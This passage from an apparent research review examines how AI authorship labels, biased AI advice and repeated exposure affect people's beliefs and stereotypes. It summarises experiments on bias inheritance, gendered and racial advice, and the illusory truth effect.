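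Conclusions about labels are also hard to draw from this experiment, because every notice stated both that AI had created the photo and that the claim was misleading. The notices differed mainly in who vouched for these statements. A false report about some refugees in a park also does not by itself attribute a trait to refugees as a group, though a reader may well do so.

### Arguments for policies

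*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that an AI label can make almost no difference. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

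Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the result by 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The data are therefore compatible with an effect of up to about two points in either direction, a fifth of the message's own effect. This makes the null result much more informative than the Spanish one, which does not rule out considerable effects. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was.

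The gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not significant. It grew to 1.82 points (interval −3.74 to 0.10) when the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label they saw, so an AI label may be slightly less effective than a human expert label. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

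It is unclear how far this applies to a claim like "men suppress their feelings". Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which most people had no firm opinion, to give the messages and labels the best chance of having an effect. Most people already have opinions about men and women, so a label should have less influence there. However, the messages offered evidence and cited experts, which gave readers something to judge besides the source. A stereotype stated without argument gives an unsure reader little to go on except who said it, so the label could matter more.

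### Fallacies and false posts

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test that would separate reduced scrutiny from resistance. After a short introduction to logical fallacies, 505 Americans rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. For each participant, either all the comments had the same label or none had a label. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

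| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every label, about 3.84 on average. People who thought an AI had written the comments therefore rated sound ones about 1.3 points above fallacious ones, compared with only half a point for people who thought a human had written them. The people with human labels also finished about three minutes sooner. Believing the author was human seems to have made them less careful. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, which counts against the idea that people examine AI-generated claims less closely.

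The ratings without a label don't fit the model above. Readers who don't know the author should fall between the two labelled groups, but their ratings were slightly lower than those for the AI label. Perhaps readers in January 2026 assumed that an unsigned comment came from a machine. Or the introduction to fallacies may have made everyone wary, and only the mention of a human author made them less so.

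One of the fallacies participants rated most highly was hasty generalisation, drawing a conclusion about a whole category from a few cases. An example is concluding that men suppress their feelings because two of your uncles are taciturn. However, Nahar and colleagues chose comments on relatively neutral subjects, so they did not test whether a human label makes hasty generalisations about social groups more convincing.

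An experiment on Chinese social media posts gave the opposite pattern. In the spring of 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and health, four accurate and four false. A red notice at the top of some posts identified the content as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points out of 5 and raised that of false posts, so people distinguished less between the two. Among people who disliked AI more, accurate posts lost more credibility. False posts on one of the two topics gained less among these people, but still gained some.

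The researchers attribute the gain to the machine heuristic, arguing that a false but factual-sounding post seems more objective when a machine has written it. They also suggest that people in China have more favourable attitudes towards AI. But the notice may simply have made readers less sure of their own judgment. Because the researchers had deliberately picked accurate posts that people found credible and false ones that people found fairly implausible, this would move both sets of ratings towards the middle, even without any special trust in machines. If the same thing happened with stereotypes, an AI label would increase belief in the crude ones most, because they are the least believed to begin with. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

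### The penalty in news

Research on AI labels has concentrated on news. A meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies. Readers considered both the source and the message slightly less credible when the label named an AI than when it named a human. The difference was larger for articles that a human had actually written, possibly because readers notice when the style does not match the label. Chatbots write their own text, so the smaller difference is the relevant one for them.

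Recent experiments still disagree about the size of the penalty. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that participants considered news articles and social media posts about equally credible whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a human, though they rated social media posts by humans slightly higher. Participants relied on much the same cues to judge both, and their prior attitudes to AI made no difference. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that participants judged AI-authored communications less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less likely to rely on them for knowledge.

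An AI label can reduce belief relative to a human label without reducing it relative to no label. In Nahar and colleagues' study, fallacious comments with the AI label scored 0.82 points lower than those with the human label, but 0.13 points higher than those with no label. Someone who reads a stereotype in a search box or a chatbot's answer usually has no human-labelled version to compare it with.

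### Expertise and suspicion

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the labels describe the AI. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, in line with how companies advertise their models. A plain "AI-generated" label doesn't imply expertise, and readers may even take it as a warning. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which identical arguments were less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the human was an expert. In another, people liked GPT-3's pro-vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Calling the AI an expert may have removed a disadvantage it would have had against the human policy expert. Gallegos and colleagues did not include a plain AI label, so they could not test this.

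Calling a source an "expert" may affect belief less when the claim is about a social group, because it is unclear what would make anyone an expert on, for example, whether men suppress their feelings.

The effect of an AI label also depends on what readers already suspect about the source. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Wei (2019) on stories about refugees, LGBTQ people and healthcare from partisan outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Readers found the stories more objective when the byline named an automated author, although they thought human authors had more expertise. This is consistent with an AI label helping mainly by removing a reason to suspect an agenda. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who have since seen chatbots make mistakes may be less influenced by an AI label.

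### Value-laden topics

Several researchers have predicted that people would object more to an AI author when the subject is political or moral. The evidence for this is weak. Kim and colleagues found a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, showed 207 Dutch participants a headline about either a rise in immigration or a private donation to the national museum, and named either a journalist or an AI as its author. The AI label made the source seem less credible for both headlines, with no significant difference between them. The label made participants less willing to share the immigration headline, but not the museum one.

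Waddell tested the prediction with 820 Americans, who read a news story about the weather or the stock market. Some versions gave only the data, while others added a contentious interpretation, for example that the heat was evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies deserved credit for rising share prices. Here too, the effect of naming an algorithm as the author did not depend on whether the story was contentious.

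The immigration headline was deliberately factual, reporting an increase in arrivals, which officials can count. None of the experiments tested a value-laden claim about what a group is like, so they provide little evidence about whether readers would object to, or defer to, a machine that described the character of immigrants.

### Whether readers notice the label

An authorship label can affect belief only if readers notice it. Waddell's articles carried the byline "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". When instructions before the article also stated who had written it, about 98 per cent of participants could later identify the author, compared with no more than 53 per cent without those instructions. The human author had a credibility advantage only among participants who had read the instructions. Across all participants, average credibility was 5.24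 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the algorithm, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations.

Recall was even worse in the Dutch experiment on headlines. Based on the percentages that Morosoli and colleagues report, only about 41 per cent of participants correctly said whether a human had written the headline, and 40 per cent did not know. The label still lowered the source's credibility, which suggests that its effect on people who noticed it was larger than the average shows.

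Poor recall cannot explain every null result. In the experiment on policy messages, 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label made no significant difference. Among participants who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Since many already suspected an AI, the label gave them less new information than it would have given people who assumed a human author. In the model above, their starting probability q₀ was well above zero, so comparing the AI label with no label captures only part of the difference between a known AI author and a known human one. This suspicion is likely to become more common as people see more AI-generated text, so the same label may have less effect in later experiments even if people's opinion of AI stays the same.

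### Credibility without belief

Many of these studies measure credibility, not belief in a particular claim. Waddell measured credibility by averaging ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the article was. Only authenticity differed significantly between the human and the algorithm as author. Accuracy averaged 5.13 for the human and 5.03 for the algorithm, and believability averaged 5.52 and 5.44, so the "credibility penalty" was largely a judgment that an algorithm's article was less authentic. Readers can reasonably judge an article less authentic and still accept every figure in it.

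People can also think less of a source without rejecting what it tells them. The survey of persuasion research describes an experiment in which participants rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use and share its advice. If stereotypes work the same way, a reader may say she has a low opinion of chatbots and still believe what one told her about men.

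Waddell also asked participants how much they agreed with two statements of the machine heuristic, that a story by an algorithm must be objective and that it must be free of bias. Average agreement was 2.89 out of 7, so most people rejected the heuristic when they saw it in words. Waddell points out that people can use a mental shortcut without being aware of it. People who called the heuristic a mistake could therefore still rely on it, while others might endorse it and never apply it to a sentence about women or migrants.

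## How people take over a bias from an AI's advice

Bias inheritance occurs when people keep repeating an AI's error after its advice has stopped. It develops over many decisions, whereas labels accompany single statements. The clearest evidence for it comes from a task unrelated to social groups.

### An error that outlasts the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and half learned the opposite rule. Some participants also saw a simulated AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It mislabelled the other ten, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark,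 as positive. In the first experiment, none of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to find the AI reliable.

The 169 psychology students in that experiment could have avoided the error by looking at the cells. On average, the 84 who worked alone misclassified 0.7 of the ten samples, while the 85 who had the AI's advice misclassified 2.2 (d = 0.59).

Two further experiments, with participants recruited online, added a phase without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

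| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then alone (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout (99) | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then alone (98) | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then AI (99) | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI still made more than three times as many errors as the others after the advice stopped. The gap between the groups' error rates fell from 29 percentage points to 13, so about 45 per cent of the AI's effect remained. In the third experiment, the error rate hardly fell, although participants could see on the screen that the AI was off. Compared with the 7 per cent error rate of people who had not yet used the AI, about 87 per cent of the effect remained. Doing the task alone first did not protect participants, whose error rate reached 37 per cent as soon as the AI came on.

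The inherited error rate varied widely between people in the third experiment, with an average of 33 per cent and a standard deviation of 38 points. This suggests that many people made few such errors while others made them most of the time. About 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that the AI is sometimes wrong evidently doesn't stop everyone from adopting its mistakes.

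### Slow recovery or a new rule

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who have stopped examining the samples may need time to start again, in which case their errors should fade. Or they may have learned a new rule, such as "40 per cent dark is dark enough". The third experiment favours the learned rule, because errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the phase without AI.

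Further evidence comes from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the original rule doesn't cover and the AI had never classified. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI put on average 3.7 of the five balanced samples in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.7 among people who had not (d = 0.61). The second experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction. If hiring works like this, an inherited bias would matter most when two applicants are about equally good and the recruiter has no clear rule for choosing between them.

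Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, later repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, half of whom had the AI's advice. Those students made more errors than the rest on the samples that the AI got wrong, both while they had the advice and afterward. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that warnings reduce how much of the AI's bias people take over but don't eliminate the effect. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen a model's predictions. The clinicians seem to have worked out the model's criteria intuitively.

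The experimental evidence is consistent but narrow. Vicente led all of these experiments and used essentially the same task in each. The phase without AI followed in the same session. Participants also had no earlier opinions about the disease, whereas almost everyone has opinions about men and women.

### Suggestions that fit or contradict a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gender stereotypes with 782 people. Participants saw photographs of young White adults and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression of each person. In the first two experiments, they chose two traits from six, of which two were typical of the male stereotype, two of the female stereotype and two of neither. They judged 24 faces without suggestions. For each of another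 24, the screen highlighted two traits that an AI had supposedly inferred from the face, but which the researchers had picked in advance.

When participants worked alone, they chose more male-typed traits for men than for women. Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes widened this gap, while those that contradicted them reversed it, so that participants described the women in more male-typed terms than the men. In the last two experiments, the researchers replaced the highlighted words with short character descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they had prompted with similar traits. The gap again widened with stereotypical descriptions and reversed with contradictory ones. Neutral descriptions removed the gap in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where the model had more freedom in its wording.

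The researchers also conclude that stereotypes spread from the AI to people more easily than challenges to stereotypes do. They divided the bias in participants' choices by the bias in the recommendations. In the second experiment, with 191 people, this share was 0.46 when the recommendations fitted the stereotypes and 0.29 when they contradicted them. But the shares would differ even if people gave both kinds of advice the same weight. Let B be a participant's own bias, R the strength of the bias in the recommendations, and w the weight she gives them. If her choices are a weighted average of the two, the shares are

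fitting the stereotype: w + (1 − w)B ÷ R

contradicting it: w − (1 − w)B ÷ R

A participant's own stereotypes raise the first share and lower the second. A weight of 0.375 in both cases, combined with a personal bias about 14 per cent as strong as the AI's, would produce shares of 0.46 and 0.29. The difference may therefore reflect only the stereotypes participants already held. Participants did accept fewer contradictory suggestions about men than stereotypical ones, but there was no such difference for women. This could mean that people resist seeing men in female-typed terms, or that they would have chosen more of the male-typed traits for men anyway.

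The reversal makes it unlikely that the AI changed what participants thought of men and women in general. Few people would abandon a lifelong stereotype and adopt its opposite during a twenty-minute session. More likely, they treated each suggestion as information about the person in the photograph, or simply chose the highlighted words. Allan and colleagues did not include a phase after the advice, so they could not test whether any of the effect lasted.

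### Instructions and descriptions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested AI advice about Black and Muslim men. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

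Without advice, neither group of participants called the police significantly more often for Black or Muslim men. Other participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for these men. Some read an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others read a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

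The table gives odds ratios with 95 per cent confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if participants called the police for 30 per cent of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean they called them for about 40 per cent of Black men.

| Odds of calling the police | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black men | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
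| Clinicians: Muslim men | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Others: Black men | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Others: Muslim men | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions let people keep their own unbiased judgment. The results for Muslim men support this well. For Black men, the intervals are wide enough that the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. But the wording clearly changed how closely people followed the model. A biased instruction to call the police roughly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased descriptive flag had no detectable effect (0.87).

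This pattern is hard to explain if the model changed people's beliefs. The description "risk of violence" is a claim about the man, and anyone who accepted it had a reason to call the police. The instruction "You should call for police help" had a larger effect, even though it makes no explicit claim about him. Participants seem to have complied with the instruction more than they believed the description. It is less certain that participants were unbiased at baseline, because the summaries mentioned race and religion openly, which may have put participants on their guard.

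People can also follow biased advice because they earn more by doing so. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair, either alone or with one of two AI systems. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well. One AI ignored gender and nationality. The other favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, and the researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

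The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very readily. Even when the AI's grades favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than blind trust. The advice still shifted the overall result. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

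Most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely, so a professional could choose the man to earn more without thinking less of women. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Someone with that attitude might discriminate while an AI recommends it and stop once the AI is removed, without changing her beliefs.

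### Whether the adviser has to be a machine

None of these experiments compared an AI's advice with the same advice from a person, so they cannot show whether people adopted the bias because it came from a machine. Glickman and Sharot (2024) made that comparison in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants classified 53 per cent as sad. Researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias towards sad, its bias was also 3 points. When the answers were random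 apart from that bias, it classified every set as sad, because the more common answer was the best prediction.

New participants then judged sets of faces over 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw an adviser's answer and decided whether to change theirs. The adviser's answers came from either the network or other people, and the researchers told participants, truthfully or not, that the adviser was an AI or a person. Each of the four combinations had 50 participants.

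| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points |

The last column compares the answers participants gave before they had any adviser with their first answers to a later set, which they gave before seeing the adviser's opinion of that set. The difference therefore measures what they had learned.

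Participants changed their answers two to three times as often when they thought the adviser who disagreed with them was an AI. The real source of the advice had much less effect on how often they changed their answers, but it mattered more for the bias they learned. Labelling the adviser as an AI had no significant effect on that bias averaged over the whole session, although the bias grew faster with the AI label (p = 0.026). Participants also became more biased when they thought the AI was a person, so an AI can pass on a bias without the machine heuristic.

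Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learn readily from AI systems partly because AI judgments vary less at random than human ones. A recruiter could more easily pick up a penalty that a program applies every time than one that a colleague applies now and then. But the network's answers were also more biased, with 65 per cent of them "sad" compared with about 55 per cent of the human answers. So although the experiment separates the effect of the label from the effect of the answers, it cannot show how much of the answers' effect came from their consistency and how much from their stronger bias.

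A second task shows that people can also learn good judgment this way. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, again answering before they saw the algorithm's estimate. When 50 people worked only with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their own estimates became about 5 points too high. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In the main experiment, 120 people used both algorithms and thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the measured influence was equal. People who don't realise they have picked up a bias have little reason to correct it.

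### Pictures of occupations

Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated photographs and 38 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent. Participants answered a question about the world without any advice on the faces, so this result is closer to a change of belief than the results for hiring or emergency calls. But they answered straight after seeing the photographs, and may have chosen White men because they had just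 seen so many. The researchers say they don't know whether the effect lasts.

Search engines can have a similar influence without generating anything. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online images show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. In their experiment, 459 Americans used Google's image search. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same kind of estimate.

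People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.5 years lower than people who uploaded one of a man for the same occupation. That difference probably overstates the influence of the search, because participants chose the pictures themselves, and those who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have been more likely to pick a young woman. Control participants, who had not seen pictures of the occupations, also gave ages about 2.2 years lower for occupations they believed were mostly female. Among people who had searched for pictures, this gap was about 0.8 years wider. That is a small effect, but it came from a single search per occupation.

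Unlike most of the judgments in this research, an estimate of average age can be checked against official figures. But participants estimated the average age of everyone in an occupation, not just the women, so the result does not directly show that they came to believe working women are younger. The evidence on hiring is weaker still. The control group, which had seen no pictures of the occupations, preferred to hire younger people in those it associated with women. This correlation across occupations does not show that searching changed anyone's preference.

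### Complying, learning a rule and believing a claim

Changed decisions are weak evidence of changed beliefs, because at least three processes can change a decision. Suppose a recruiter rejects more women while using a program that marks women down. She may only be following its scores. She may have learned a rule, such as giving less credit for experience that women applicants tend to have, without holding any opinion about women. Or she may have come to believe a claim about women, such as that they are less committed to their jobs. Each process would lead to different behaviour after the firm removes the program.

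| What happened to her | Similar applications | Borderline applications | Questions about women outside hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She complied | Bias stops | No bias | Same answers as before |
| She learned a rule | Bias continues | Bias spreads | Same answers as before |
| She came to believe a claim | Bias continues | Bias spreads | Different answers |

The experiments by Allan, Adam, Gaudeul and their colleagues ended while participants still had the AI's advice, so they provide no data for any of these columns. Compliance alone could explain their results, and the strong effect of instructions and the quick reversal of stereotypes suggest that it explains much of them.

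Compliance cannot explain Vicente and Matute's results, because their participants repeated the error after the advice stopped and extended it to balanced samples. The participants may have picked up an unspoken habit, or they may have concluded that the AI's advice was a better guide to the disease than the instructions, which would mean they had come to believe a claim about tissue. Asking them to write down the correct rule at the end would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

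A learned rule can also be hard to see in overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) analysed decisions with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how much evidence she requires before saying yes. If H is the share of true cases to which she says yes, F the share of false ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two quantities are

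discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A recruiter who accepts 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. If she later accepts 90 and 34 per cent, her d′ is still about 1.7, but her c has fallen to about −0.4, so she accepts applicants on less evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that AI recommendations lowered people's thresholds in this way while their performance stayed the same, and that expertise did not prevent it. If a program lowered a recruiter's threshold for men only, she would treat men and women differently without needing to believe anything new about either, and she might still judge applicants of each sex as well as before.

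The last column of the table concerns prejudiced claims and has the least evidence. The experiments with pictures came closest to testing it, because researchers asked participants about the world instead of asking for a decision, but they asked immediately and about the same occupations that participants had just seen. In a better test, recruiters would use either a biased or an unbiased program for several weeks and then stop. Some time later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, researchers would ask them what percentage of women and of men leave a job within three years. If recruiters who had used the biased program gave a higher figure for women than the other recruiters did, the program would have changed their belief without ever stating the claim.

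A biased rule learned from an AI might later lead to a prejudiced belief. A recruiter who keeps marking women down will produce a record in which men score higher. If she trusts her own fairness, or that of the program that trained her, she may take that record as evidence that women are weaker candidates.

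## Whether repeated exposure makes stereotypes seem true

Repetition can change people's beliefs even if they don't trust or rely on the source, whereas a recruiter who inherits a program's bias has relied on the program. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. If it applies to stereotypes, a search box that keeps suggesting "men suppress their feelings" could make that claim more believable, even to people who distrust search suggestions.

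Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants judged lists of plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", though it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer with each session, and the increase was as large for false statements as for true ones.

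Most researchers now use a shorter version. In an exposure phase, participants read some statements, often while rating how interesting they are. In a test phase, usually on the same day, they rate the truth of those statements mixed in with new ones. The effect is the mean truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

### Why repetition can feel like evidence

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A sentence is easier to process the second time. In ordinary life, ease is somewhat correlated with truth, because people are likely to repeat the true version of a fact more often than any one of its many false versions. People learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, and they make mistakes when a sentence is easy to process only because they read it recently. Reber and Schwarz (1999) produced a similar illusion without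 repetition by showing that statements seemed truer when the print was easier to read.

Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, holds that a statement seems true to the extent that a person has memories of the things its words refer to and those memories fit together. Reading "Italians are family-oriented" activates what someone knows about Italians and about families, and strengthens the link between the two. The next time she reads the sentence, it fits better with her memories.

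The fluency and referential accounts are compatible, since well-connected ideas are also easier to process. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, describe referential theory as an attempt to explain where the fluency comes from. But the two accounts can make different predictions. A legible font creates no new links in memory, so its effect on belief is easier to explain by fluency alone. The accounts also differ on contradictions, which are a more important case. Someone who has read "men seldom suppress their feelings" has already encountered every idea in "men suppress their feelings", so the second sentence should be easier to process. If only ease of processing mattered, rebutting a stereotype would make it somewhat more credible. Referential theory predicts no such gain, because the two sentences link the same ideas in incompatible ways. Ye, Attali and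 colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, cite Udry and Barber for the view that repetition raises belief only when the meaning stays the same.

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even when the wording changes. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio showed 262 Americans true news headlines three times each, either in identical words or in three versions from different outlets. Participants then rated the truth of headlines on a scale from 1 to 6. New headlines averaged 3.64, headlines repeated word for word 3.84, and headlines seen before only in other wordings 3.81. The last two figures did not differ significantly. A chatbot seldom words an answer the same way twice, but this result suggests that reading a stereotype in four phrasings will affect a user about as much as reading the same sentence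 four times.

### How much belief rises

Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96 per cent of studies of the effect reported a significant result, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Ye and colleagues found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can also be a sign of unpublished results. After correcting for this, they estimated the average effect at g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is between small and medium by convention.

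The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements, 0.33 for false ones, and 0.31 for statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions. These differences were not significant, so repetition would do little to change how well people tell true claims from false ones if they saw both equally often. But if a search engine keeps suggesting that men suppress their feelings and never suggests that many men talk freely, repetition makes only the first claim seem more true.

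The effect also varies a lot around the average. If the underlying effects follow a normal curve, the spread that Ye and colleagues report implies that about one in five is below zero. Some of these come from experiments that gave participants cues that a statement was false. The effect was only 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) for news headlines, compared with 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia. Researchers usually pick trivia that hardly anyone knows, whereas many of the headlines came from research on misinformation and were less ambiguous. Readers may also be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. Stereotypes are probably most like a third category, opinion-based claims, for which the effect was 0.47. That estimate is based on just 12 effect sizes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.73.

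Repetition had a much smaller effect on belief when people judged a statement's truth as soon as they encountered it. The effect was 0.10 in that case, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read or listened, as someone does when glancing at search suggestions while looking for something else.

Few experiments have used more than three repetitions, although people may encounter a common stereotype hundreds of times. Hassan and Barber showed participants obscure but true statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", up to 9 times in one experiment (51 people) and up to 27 times in another (57 people). A week later, participants rated how true these statements and new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

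| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single exposure produced half of the total gain, and nine exposures produced more than nine-tenths of it. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line:

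rating = a + b ln(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of n + 1 adds the same amount, so going from 1 exposure to 3 adds as much as going from 13 to 27. The curve never levels off completely, but the gains soon become too small to matter. The early gains were large in these experiments, and Hassan and Barber think the effect may have been stronger because participants sat through hundreds of statements and stopped paying close attention.

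Pennycook and colleagues found that repetition did not increase belief in "The Earth is a perfect square". Hassan and Barber, however, cite Fazio and colleagues as evidence that repetition works even on statements like this one. Both can be right, because a change in belief can be too small to change an answer. Suppose a person's impression of a statement varies along a normal curve, she answers "true" when it passes some threshold, and repetition moves the curve up by a fifth of a standard deviation (an invented figure). If her average impression started at the threshold, her chance of answering "true" would rise from 50 to 58 per cent. If it started three standard deviations below, the chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, which no ordinary experiment would detect. An experiment could therefore miss the effect of repetition on a slur that nearly every participant rejects.

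### Flattering stereotypes

Tasbas and Unkelbach (2022), in *Repeating stereotypes*, applied the method to invented groups. Participants learned positive stereotypes about two groups of aliens, but encountered one group's stereotypes repeatedly. In a mock hiring task based on the aliens' short CVs, they then preferred candidates from the group with the repeated stereotypes, and they later rated those stereotypes as truer. A second experiment found the same pattern and ruled out several other explanations, including better memory for the repeated traits and a liking for what is familiar.

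Participants rated the stereotypes only after making their hiring decisions, so belief may not have caused the preference. Some may have convinced themselves of a group's virtues after favouring it. Still, the result suggests that compliments to one group can harm another. A chatbot that keeps describing men as decisive could keep a woman from getting a job, even if it never mentions women.

Participants knew nothing about the aliens beyond what the researchers told them. People have their own experience of real groups, and they have usually heard the stereotypes about them many times. Mattavelli and colleagues tested whether one more exposure, lasting two seconds, would still make a difference. In their first experiment, with 60 Americans, it raised the average truth rating by 0.21 points on the six-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's length. In the second, 90 people used a scale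 from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 63.2 to 65.6, or about 2 per cent of the scale's length, even though the instructions had described the statements as stereotypes.

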